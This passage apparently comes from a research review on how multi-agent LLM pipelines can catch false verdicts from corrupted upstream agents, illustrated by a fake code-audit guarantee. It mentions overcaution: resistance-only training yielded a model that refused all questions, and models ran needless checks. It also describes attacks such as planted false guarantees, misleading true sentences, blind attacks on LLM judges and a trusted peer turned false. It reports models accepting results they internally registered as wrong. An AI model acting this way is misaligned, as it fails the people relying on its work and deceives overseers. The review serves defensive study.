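3. Code adds the results to the audit prompt. It keeps the confirmed claims, marks the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones under a heading that says the code contradicts them.
4. The model audits the function and gives its verdict.

On the development set, verify-show raised detection with false guarantees from 59% to 72%. A version that silently removed refuted claims gained only 6 points, so telling the auditor that a claim is false seems to help more than removing the claim. Combining verify-show with committing first also gained only 6 points.

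Liu and Gao then fixed the method and their analysis in advance and ran one test on 300 new pairs.

| Model | Detection with false guarantees | Functions gained / lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% | 23 / 6 | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% → 84% | 15 / 7 | 0.13 |

The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be chance. With true notes, deepseek-chat's accuracy did not change, while the share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus detected fell by 5 points, which could also be chance. The check clearly made deepseek-chat more likely to dispute the false guarantees, which it did in 114 of 141 answers, up from 56. qwen-plus did not dispute them more often.

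For deepseek-chat, the 12-point gain was larger than the harm from the false guarantees, which had lowered its detection on these functions by about 6 points compared with true notes. The extra gain may have come from the refuted guarantees themselves, because telling the auditor that the code contradicts the claim "the length is checked" directs it to the flaw. The fabricated guarantees always concerned the operations that the real fix had changed, so the method might help less against a false report that is vaguer or concerns another part of the code.

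Verify-show doubles the number of model calls, though the checking call is short because it returns only a status and a quotation for each claim.

### How often a refutation is right

Before relying on such a checker, a developer needs to know how often it rejects true claims. Liu and Gao measured this for deepseek-chat.

| Type of claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
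| False guarantee | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| True guarantee | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True alarm | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 guarantees and one in twenty is false. The checker refutes 38 of the 50 false guarantees and 19 of the 950 true ones. The share of refutations that are right is

38 / (38 + 19) = 67%

If the reviewer accepts every guarantee that the checker did not refute, it accepts 943, of which 12 are false. The share of false guarantees it accepts falls from 5% to 1.3%. Accepting only confirmed guarantees would reduce that share further, to about 0.6%, but the reviewer would then also set aside 95 true guarantees.

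The 67% figure depends heavily on how often the checker refutes true guarantees. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 1% to 6%. At 1%, 80% of refutations would be right, and at 6%, only 40% would be. A refutation is therefore a good reason to look at the code again, but weak grounds for rejecting the change automatically.

The 1.3% is also an average over mostly honest guarantees. The checker fails to refute a single planted false guarantee 24% of the time, and an attacker who plants several gets several chances. The checker refuted all the false claims in only 36 of 57 vulnerable functions with false guarantees.

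The checker is much less useful for alarms because it refutes 45% of the true ones. If 50 of 1,000 alarms were false, it would refute about 40 false alarms and 428 true ones, so only 8% of its refutations would be right. Even if half of all alarms were false, only 64% would be right. In the length-check example, a pipeline that discarded refuted alarms could lose a correct warning that the check was missing. It would be safer to use the checker only on guarantees and pass every alarm to the auditor.

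### Checks that use the same false source

The checker in the code audits could read the real function, but under the VERIFY instruction the model sent its follow-up call to the same corrupted tool. This probably explains part of why the instruction had only a modest effect.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, examined how much a check depends on the evidence it returns. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, agents answer questions about small data tables. The benchmark changes what a tool reports but leaves the table intact. For example, the tool may give the correct highest revenue but attach it to the wrong store. The agent can find the error by looking at the rows.

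In the main comparison, only the first relevant tool result was false. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 118 tasks using each of four methods.

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Second attempt from the beginning, without seeing the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt, with an instruction to check the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
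| The same, with a checklist of common errors in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

Starting again worked at least as well as checking, because the second attempt could read true data. The low score for the plain instruction to check may be partly a scoring error. On the 20 tasks that people also graded, the automatic scorer gave this method 80%, while the human graders gave it 100%, the same as starting again. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that checking is worse than a retry, but it does show that developers should compare any checking instruction with a simple retry before crediting it for an improvement.

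Tao and Yin then controlled the evidence available at the second stage, running each of 24 tasks on public data twice. With fresh, correct evidence, agents that started again were right in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. When the evidence was still false, both groups were wrong in every run.

In a larger set of 1,572 runs, later tool results could also be false. Agents adopted the planted answer after a relevant check in 101 runs, and in 78 of these every check returned false evidence. The other 23 runs included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could match only one of those results to the correct answer. These runs are therefore weak evidence that agents ignore the truth when they find it.

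In the length-check example, a corrupted auditor would probably repeat its false report if asked to look again. The reviewer has to open the file itself or use another source that the attacker does not control.

### True statements that support a wrong conclusion

Checking each claim also fails when every claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, meant to be supported by the original text, to medical abstracts and code. In one case, they correctly noted that a memory write stayed within its limits. The model changed its verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe" with 98% confidence, although the code still had an unrelated flaw that let an attacker insert HTML into a page.

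With up to ten attempts per question, these sentences overturned an average of 54.9% of the correct answers from eight commercial models and 80.0% of those from ten open models. The results for code probably overstate the danger. On an evenly balanced set of vulnerable and harmless functions, the open models were right only 54.4% of the time before the attack, so many of their correct answers may have been guesses. The medical results are more informative because the commercial models initially answered 71.4% of those questions correctly. The attack overturned 57.8% of these correct answers.

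Hu, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Luna to check the sentences that had misled it. In one check, the model judged whether the original text supported the sentence. In the other, it tried to find the added sentence. In medicine, 83.1% of the sentences passed the first check and went undetected in the second, and in code 90.9% did. The second check also raised false alarms on 25.6% of unaltered medical texts, but on only 2.2% of unaltered code.

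A debate between three models did not solve the problem, because all three had read the misleading sentence. In a sample where half of the teams began with the wrong answer, 59.5% were wrong after the debate.

Verify-show would probably confirm such a sentence, since it tests only whether the code supports each claim. To catch the error, a reviewer would also have to ask whether the confirmed claims cover every risk in the code. Confirming a true statement about one memory write does not reveal the missing length check elsewhere in the program.

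### Checkers that see only a summary

Even a careful checker can fail if the pipeline hides the evidence it needs. A system may combine several actions into one entry, report only the result of a sub-agent's work, or shorten the earlier history to save space. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured the effect on seven models that judged recorded agent runs. Each model saw the full record and versions with some steps hidden, while the run and its correct verdict stayed the same.

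Of the cases the model judged correctly with the full record, it gave a wrong verdict or none in 31.0% when the system combined actions, 30.9% when the system hid a sub-agent's work, and 20.3% when the system shortened the history.

Different ways of checking produced different failures. These are the rates when the system combined actions:

| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
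| Identify the supporting evidence first | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identify the evidence, then audit the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Asking for evidence made wrong verdicts less common but left many cases undecided. That would be worthwhile for a reviewer that can merge code, provided the system blocks the merge when there is no verdict, although it would cause more false rejections. The rates for the three methods are not strictly comparable because each method started with a different set of correct verdicts.

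Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but made wrong 5.2% of those that had stayed correct. A smaller test with two models tried to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of asking again. Asking again with the same shortened record recovered 22.5 to 33.1% of lost verdicts, so some of the losses came from ordinary variation in the models' answers. Restoring only the names and order of the actions recovered 34.0 to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6 to 82.5%.

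A checker in the length-check example therefore needs the code as well as the audit report. If it sees only the report's claim that "line 12 checks the length", it can judge whether the report is consistent but not whether it is true.

### Changing the evidence to test the judge

Counterfactual evaluation tests whether a verdict depends on the evidence at all. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, applied it to models that grade submissions against a known correct answer. They studied blind attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know that answer and tries to win approval whatever it is. If E is the judge's decision, q the question and s the submission, a blind attack satisfies

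P(E(q, s, a) = accept) = P(E(q, s, a′) = accept)

for any two reference answers a and a′. To detect this, the system asks the judge to grade the submission twice, first against the true answer and then against a deliberately false one. For a question about the name of a band, the false answer might be "Penguin". The system accepts a submission only if it passes the first test and fails the second. If it passes both, the system reports an attack.

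The researchers tested 600 correct answers and 600 attacks. Each pair of numbers below lists ordinary grading first and the two-part test second.

| Judge | Attacks accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 → 1 | 591 → 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 → 2 | 587 → 568 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 → 127 | 541 → 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 → 265 | 534 → 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 → 33 | 536 → 121 |

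The stronger models did well, but the test favoured the defence. Each attack only reworded the question, and the ordinary prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question". The second prompt explicitly told it to accept a rephrased question, which made this attack easy to detect. A different kind of attack might pass the two-part test. The weaker models often failed to follow the second prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected most correct answers.

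The method also needs a known correct answer, which a reviewer in a pipeline doesn't have. A version for code review could alter the program instead. After the reviewer approved a change, the system would give it the same audit report with code that definitely lacked the length check. If the reviewer approved that code too, its first approval probably rested on the report, and the system could discard that approval. Liu and colleagues did not test this use.

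## Training models to verify upstream verdicts

Developers can also train a model to question false upstream verdicts, much as they already train models to ignore injected commands. Unlike prompts and separate checking calls, training changes the model itself. Verdicts are harder to train for because most of them are true, whereas a model can safely ignore nearly every command it finds in a web page. A model that rejects every verdict gains nothing from working with other agents.

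### Keeping right answers and accepting corrections

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, measure both sides of the problem. They ask a model a question on its own and then ask again with answers from its peers, which are other agents working on the same question. Resistance, R, is the share of its right answers that the model keeps. Utility, U, is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. If the model is right on a share p of questions alone, its accuracy after hearing from its peers is

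A = pR + (1 − p)U

Suppose a reviewer judges 70% of code changes correctly by itself. If it ignores every report (R = 1, U = 0), its accuracy stays at 70%. If it keeps 90% of its right judgements (R = 0.9) and corrects half of its wrong ones (U = 0.5), its accuracy rises to 78%. Training that raises R by reducing U to zero therefore leaves the pipeline no more accurate than the reviewer alone.

Untrained models tend to follow others too readily. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open models on seven sets of questions. Agreement among peers misled initially correct models much more easily than it corrected initially wrong ones. Labelling the peers as authorities made models more likely to follow them, whether or not the peers were right.

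*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of correct multiple-choice answers across 23 open models, and 71.0% when the models had to recall a fact without options. It also scored existing remedies on both resistance and receptiveness to peers, and concluded that they trade one for the other.

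### Examples, preferences and rewards

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. They trained the models on factual questions with simulated search results, some of which were false.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses, but gives it no examples of bad responses labelled as bad. The first version used 194 recorded runs in which a Qwen model received true search results and answered correctly. The second added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B received a false result and resisted it.

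Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, much as SecAlign does. In each of the 327 pairs, the preferred response resisted a false search result and the rejected one adopted it. None of the pairs trained the model to use a true result, so this method carries some risk of teaching general distrust.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer each prompt several times, here four, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. There were 452 questions, each presented once with true results and once with false ones. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 in both cases and any other answer earned 0, so always trusting the results or always distrusting them would not be a good strategy. When all four answers are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This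 probably happened often with false results, because the model then had to know the answer itself.

The table gives accuracy with true search results, then the adoption rate with false ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% / 83.1% | 94.5% / 68.8% | 95.5% / 67.2% |
| Imitation, true results only | 91.6% / 81.9% | 83.5% / 80.9% | 88.3% / 61.2% |
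| Imitation, with examples of resistance | 90.7% / 78.6% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 91.9% / 71.6% |
| DPO | 91.1% / 78.4% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 95.2% / 66.1% |
| GRPO | 92.1% / 80.6% | 94.7% / 71.3% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

DPO lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The drops in the other two models could be due to chance. GRPO preserved accuracy, but adoption rose in two of the three models, and all three changes in adoption could also be due to chance.

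Training on examples of resistance helped Qwen3-30B but made GPT-OSS-20B about ten points worse. All the examples came from Qwen, so the other two models were imitating a different model's way of working. This may be why imitation training lowered their accuracy by 4 to 11 points even when the search results were true.

Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma-4-12B with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on each word of the student's own answers. Accuracy with true results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

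These results are weak evidence that training can't work. The researchers trained small add-on adapters on a few hundred examples and evaluated each trained model once. Search was also a hard first test, because a model that learned to search again would have found the same falsehood. The false results imitated a faulty tool, and nobody adjusted them to defeat the training.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) reports a similar outcome for retrieved text that mixed supported facts with misleading statements and planted instructions. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The gains were modest and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the trained model was no better at ignoring the planted instructions.

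### Models that register a false result and still use it

In the arithmetic tests, two Qwen models often wrote down the correct value in their reasoning and then reported the false one. Yang and colleagues looked for the same gap in the internal activity of the original versions of the three models they had trained. They recorded this activity just after the code executor returned a number, and kept only runs in which the model then accepted that number. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activity whether the number was true or false.

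The probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. Given one run with a true result and one with a false result, a probe would almost always identify the false one, even though the model had accepted both.

However, the probe may respond to something simpler than falsehood. Some of the false numbers were up to about 100 times too large or too small, and others had the wrong sign, so the probe could have identified them by their appearance. A classifier can also find a pattern that the model doesn't use in its decision.

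Steering tests this last point by changing the model's activity and observing its answer. The researchers averaged the difference in activity between false and true results on 200 problems. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it worked on 100 other problems.

| Model | Strength | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results | Accuracy, true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
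| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.5 | 29% | 36% | not measured |

A gentle push along the difference the researchers extracted made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false numbers and find more correct ones, without harming its work when the tool was right. With a full-strength push, it adopted almost no false numbers, but it was right only 10% of the time with a working tool and gave no usable answer in 38 of the 100 runs with false results. Gemma-4-31B became less accurate when pushed the same way and more accurate when pushed the opposite way, so the extracted difference does not simply control distrust.

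Together, the reasoning records and the probes suggest that models that accept a false arithmetic result have often noticed a problem but not acted on it. More knowledge would do little to fix this, and rewarding correct answers might do more. Yang and colleagues trained their models only on search, where a model often has nothing to check the false result against. They did not try GRPO on the code executor, although untrained models can solve most of those problems without the tool.

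### Training on persuasion in both directions

The clearest evidence that one-sided training backfires comes from an experiment with trivia questions. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about each question for up to four turns. At each turn, either one model tried to persuade the other through logic, emotion or a show of credibility, or the listener replied by accepting or resisting. They kept every alternative reply, which produced a tree of possible conversations.

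They scored each reply y by whether it contained the right answer and how many right answers followed from it:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the replies y′ that directly follow y

A reply such as "I disagree" can therefore score well without containing an answer, if it leads to one. The researchers formed preference pairs from replies to the same message that gave different answers and had different scores. In some pairs the preferred reply resisted a wrong claim, and in others it accepted a right one. Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds, then trained with supervised examples followed by DPO. They call this persuasion-balanced training.

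They tested the models on new conversations, half of which pushed the model from a right answer towards a wrong one and half of which did the reverse. The table gives the share of right answers the models kept, then the share of corrections they accepted.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
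| Acceptance only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training only on resistance cut the largest model's acceptance of correct advice from 61.5% to 13.7% without making it more resistant. In another test, some runs of this training produced a model that refused to answer any questions. Balanced training improved both measures in the two Llama models. In Mistral-7B, it more than doubled resistance but reduced acceptance by about six percentage points.

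Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. A persuader argued for a false answer over several rounds, and Llama-3.1-70B adopted the falsehood in 60.8% of cases before training and 22.7% after balanced training. Training only on resistance lowered the rate further, to 15.1%, but a test made up entirely of false claims can be misleading because it doesn't measure whether the model also rejects true ones. The persuader's arguments were not designed to defeat the trained model, so an adaptive attack might do better.

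Balanced training also helped a strong model working with a weak one. When Llama-3.1-70B, without this training, answered first and then discussed the question with Llama-3.1-8B, the pair's accuracy fell by 82% of the gap between the two models. With the training, it fell by 18% of the gap.

However, the trained models had not learned to check anything. The researchers used six features of the exchange, including how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was right, to predict whether the 8B model would change its answer. Only the probabilities the model itself assigned to its current answer and to the alternative mattered, and those two alone predicted its choice 95.9% of the time. In effect, the model chose whichever answer seemed more plausible.

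This works for trivia because plausible answers are more often right. It would work less well against an attacker, who can choose a plausible falsehood. Length checks are common in C programs, so a false report of one would seem plausible.

### Training under peer pressure

Song and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters for KAIROS, a simulated quiz. For each question, they recorded the model's own answer and wrote the peers' answers based on it. Some peers repeated the model's answer, while others contradicted a right answer with the wrong option that the model had rated most likely, as a well-informed attacker would. They also invented a history for each peer, in which it had agreed with the model's past answers anywhere from never to always.

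Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 questions with the right answers made the models easier to sway, lowering resistance by about 16 points while raising utility by about 7. The gains came mainly in easy cases, and the trained models could do worse against plausible wrong answers than they did before training.

GRPO with a reward for the right final answer did better, keeping most of the gain in utility and returning resistance to within a point of its original level. Extra rewards for staging an internal debate did not help. Even the best version did worse with peers, averaging 60.7% compared with 65.6% when answering alone. The paper's abstract describes this training as reducing robustness compared with the untrained models, while its results section describes the trained and untrained models as comparable.

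Models trained without peers sometimes scored well alone but lost more accuracy when peers were present than models trained with them. A developer who wants a reviewer to handle audit reports should therefore probably train it with audit reports in the prompt rather than rely on its general skill at reviewing code.

The untrained Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers when the peers contradicting it had never agreed with it in the invented histories, but only 54.0% when they had always agreed. GRPO training raised the second figure to 57.7%. A model may often be right to give extra weight to a familiar source, but the KAIROS histories recorded only whether peers had agreed with the model, and agreement shows that a peer is reliable only if the model is.

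### Learning which agents to trust

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) train models to judge a peer by its track record. They reason that a model often can't tell whether a difficult answer is right, but may be able to tell which peers have usually been right before.

The researchers first showed that rewarding correct answers does not teach a model to judge its peers' reliability. They gave Qwen2.5-3B mathematics problems with the answers and reasoning of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with both peers' answers to five earlier questions. After training with GRPO, the model scored 86.5%. When the researchers swapped the peers, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model had been picking the better-looking answer and ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7%,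 compared with 64.9% for the same model trained to work alone. Because one peer was always right during training, rewarding correct answers had taught the model to depend on its peers.

Their method, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and the peers' answers to them. It names the most reliable peer and earns a reward of 1 if it is right.
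2. The model sees the new question, the peers' answers to it and its own conclusion from the first stage. It earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

Hiding the new question during the first stage is essential. In one-stage training, adding the reward for naming the reliable peer lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version that showed peers' answers without their reasoning. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers instead of the history. With two stages and both rewards, accuracy was 81.1% in that version and 100% when the peers' reasoning was visible.

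The history does not show which earlier answers were right, so the model has to work that out itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult general questions, most models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, the stronger models did so at least 85% of the time. Two small trained models did so only 40 to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

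The main tests used four peers. In the adversarial version, one was always right and the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions with the peers' reasoning visible. The last column shows accuracy when the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two stages | Two stages, trusted peer turns false |
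|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

The two-stage structure contributed more to these gains than training did. Zhou and colleagues trained only the two Qwen models, while the others just followed the two-stage prompts. The Qwen models scored the same on this test before and after training, at 90.0% and 82.2%. On GPQA, training raised Qwen3-4B from 57.5% to 70.0%, but with 40 questions that is a difference of five answers.

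The method also helps most when the peers are dishonest in a simple way. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were four ordinary models of unequal ability making honest mistakes.

### When a trusted agent turns false

The last column of the table shows results with a corrupted sender. An attacker who takes over an auditor with a good record also gains the trust that record earned, and four of the five models did worse in this case than alone. On GPQA, without seeing its peers' reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.5% to 35.0% when the trusted peer began giving false answers, compared with 90.0% alone. An attacker who controls an agent from the start could also answer honestly until the agent had earned a good record.

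An attacker could exploit the same trust by forging a report under a reliable auditor's name. A system that uses track records therefore needs signatures or some other proof of who sent each message.

GPT-5-mini's performance fell only slightly when its trusted peer started giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it weighed the peer's record against its own check of the answer. They tried to get other models to do the same by adding each model's independent answer to the second stage. This is similar to Liu and Gao's design, in which the auditor committed to a verdict first.

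When all four peers were wrong on GPQA questions, the extra answer raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% with the peers' answers alone to 55.0%. The model scored 72.5% without the misleading history, so the extra answer made up for only part of the harm done by the track record. Zhou and colleagues say that training should include such cases, and warn that trust built on history could be used for manipulation.

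### Needless checks

A model trained heavily to catch false verdicts might check everything. Chu and Huang count this as an error in their benchmark, which tells models how reliable a partner is and the cost of each check and mistake. Each scenario's rules are complete, so they can calculate the lowest-cost action at every step. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the model does next and the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check.

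In one scenario, an archive team could test one of its sources at a cost of 0.30 units. The test would reduce later losses by an average of only 0.046 units, but six of the seven models ran it. Across the 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip the test, the models tested anyway 108 times. In 61 of these cases, the test could not have improved any later decision. Gemini 3.8 Flash tested in 26 of the 32 scenarios, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 5.

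Some models also skipped checks they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where a test was worth running, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 5. Giving models the exact probabilities did not reliably help. In the scenarios used to try this, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

The same calculation applies to the missing length check. Liu and Gao's checker refuted 76% of false guarantees and 2% of true ones. Suppose 5% of an auditor's guarantees are false, and write L for the cost of accepting a false guarantee, F for the cost of wrongly rejecting a true one and C for the cost of the check. Checking every guarantee is then worthwhile if

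(0.05 × 0.76)L − (0.95 × 0.02)F > C, or 0.038L − 0.019F > C

The check is almost always worth doing for a merge that could let an attacker take over a machine, because L is so large, but it may not be for a spelling correction.

The 5% error rate covers only honest mistakes. When an attacker has targeted a change, the guarantee is certain to be false, and the check is worth 0.76L, twenty times the first term above. The partner agents in Chu and Huang's environment fail with stated probabilities and never choose when to fail. A model trained to minimise cost in such an environment would learn to stop checking reliable agents, and an attacker could wait until it did. The harm a mistake would cause is therefore a safer guide to when to check than the sender's past accuracy.

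Training against an opponent that learns could address part of this problem. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses GRPO to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacker writes a user's request, the tools and their outputs, including malicious content, and the defender tries to complete the task safely over several steps. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. The method covers malicious content in general, so a version for injected verdicts would need an attacker that plants false conclusions and a reward that also penalises the defender for rejecting true ones.

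## Comparing several independent sources

A model trained to doubt false verdicts still makes mistakes, and a single mistake is enough for an attacker. A pipeline can instead ask several agents or tools the same question and have code combine their verdicts, so that one corrupted sender doesn't decide the result. In the length-check example, five auditors might review the change, and code would merge it only if enough of them called it safe.

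### How a vote changes the error rate

Suppose each auditor is wrong about 10% of changes and their errors are independent, meaning that one auditor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. If an attacker controls two of the five auditors and both falsely report that the missing length check exists, a mistake by any of the other three gives the wrong answer a majority. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This assumes that every honest error supports the attacker, as it must when the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe". If all five auditors rely on the same poisoned page, they will all make the same error, and voting will not reduce the error rate.

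A developer can also require a larger quorum, the minimum number of "safe" votes needed to merge.

| Votes needed | Vulnerable change merged, no attacker | Vulnerable change merged, attacker controls two | Sound change blocked, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41.0% |

A larger quorum makes false approvals rarer but blocks more legitimate work. It also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker who controls two auditors could block every sound change under either of the stricter rules.

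In computer science, a Byzantine component is one that may fail or lie in arbitrary ways. In the classical result, a network can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that networks of seven language-model agents far exceeded this limit on school mathematics problems, tolerating up to six malicious members. No vote could achieve this, so the remaining honest agent was probably solving the problems itself, which would not help with questions it couldn't answer alone.

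The classical guarantees also assume a fixed number of faulty members and behaviour that others can verify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that language models meet neither condition. Models that have to negotiate an agreement rather than vote may not reach one, and this accounted for most of the failures in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026).

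### Agreement without independence

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

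More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Each correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, and models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A false guarantee that deceives one auditor may therefore deceive several.

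Sharing evidence causes a further loss of independence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines a redundant report as one for which

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the fact in question, R is the set of reports already received, and I measures how much information about Θ the new report Z adds to R. Bara had a model write between one and 32 reports on the same evidence, then combined them as though they were independent. The true value fell within the calculated uncertainty range 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because the range had become so narrow.

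Bara proves that no method can reliably tell copies from independent confirmations using the reports alone, because copying and independent confirmation can produce identical text. Bara also tested a method that groups similar reports and counts each group as one source. Changing how the reports presented their evidence changed the count by an average of 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources changed it by 0.04. The system therefore needs provenance records that show which evidence each report came from.

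Models often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models news reports containing false claims about invented people. When three outlets instead of one carried the same report, Llama 3.2's acceptance of the claims rose from 6% to 71%, and phi4's rose from 21% to 90%. Telling these two models that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims when told this, but it also stopped accepting nearly all the true ones, since it had no other evidence.

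Removing the copies before the model read them worked better. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, code grouped reports that seemed to derive from one another and showed the model one report per group. Without this defence, Phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the false claims. With it, Phi4 accepted 9% when the attacker used plain copies, 14% when the attacker reworded them and 34% when the attacker also invented new details. The defence also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for Phi4 and 10 points for Llama. Metales and colleagues offer no defence against outlets that coordinate on a falsehood without copying each other.

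A final judge may not notice the common source either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the decision came from a majority vote or from a judge with access to the original material.

### Conflicting tools in a cyber-threat investigation

If tools may be corrupted, a system can compare their verdicts with evidence the tools don't control. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on recorded network traffic. Four detectors labelled each flow (the record of one connection). A language model then used their labels and stated confidence to classify the flow as harmless or as one of five types of attack. The model could also abstain and refer the case to a person. Two detectors were almost perfect, one was right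 99.3% of the time, and one was right 81.3% of the time.

Zhang then corrupted one, two or three detectors so that they gave the same false verdict, reporting real attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as an attack. The corrupted detectors stated the same confidence as they normally did when they were right.

Zhang's defence, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, works as follows:

1. Code counts the detectors' votes equally and ignores their stated confidence.
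2. Code compares the flow's raw measurements with labelled examples from earlier traffic. It calculates a trust score for each type of traffic y.
3. If at most one detector disagrees and the score supports the leading verdict, the system accepts that verdict.
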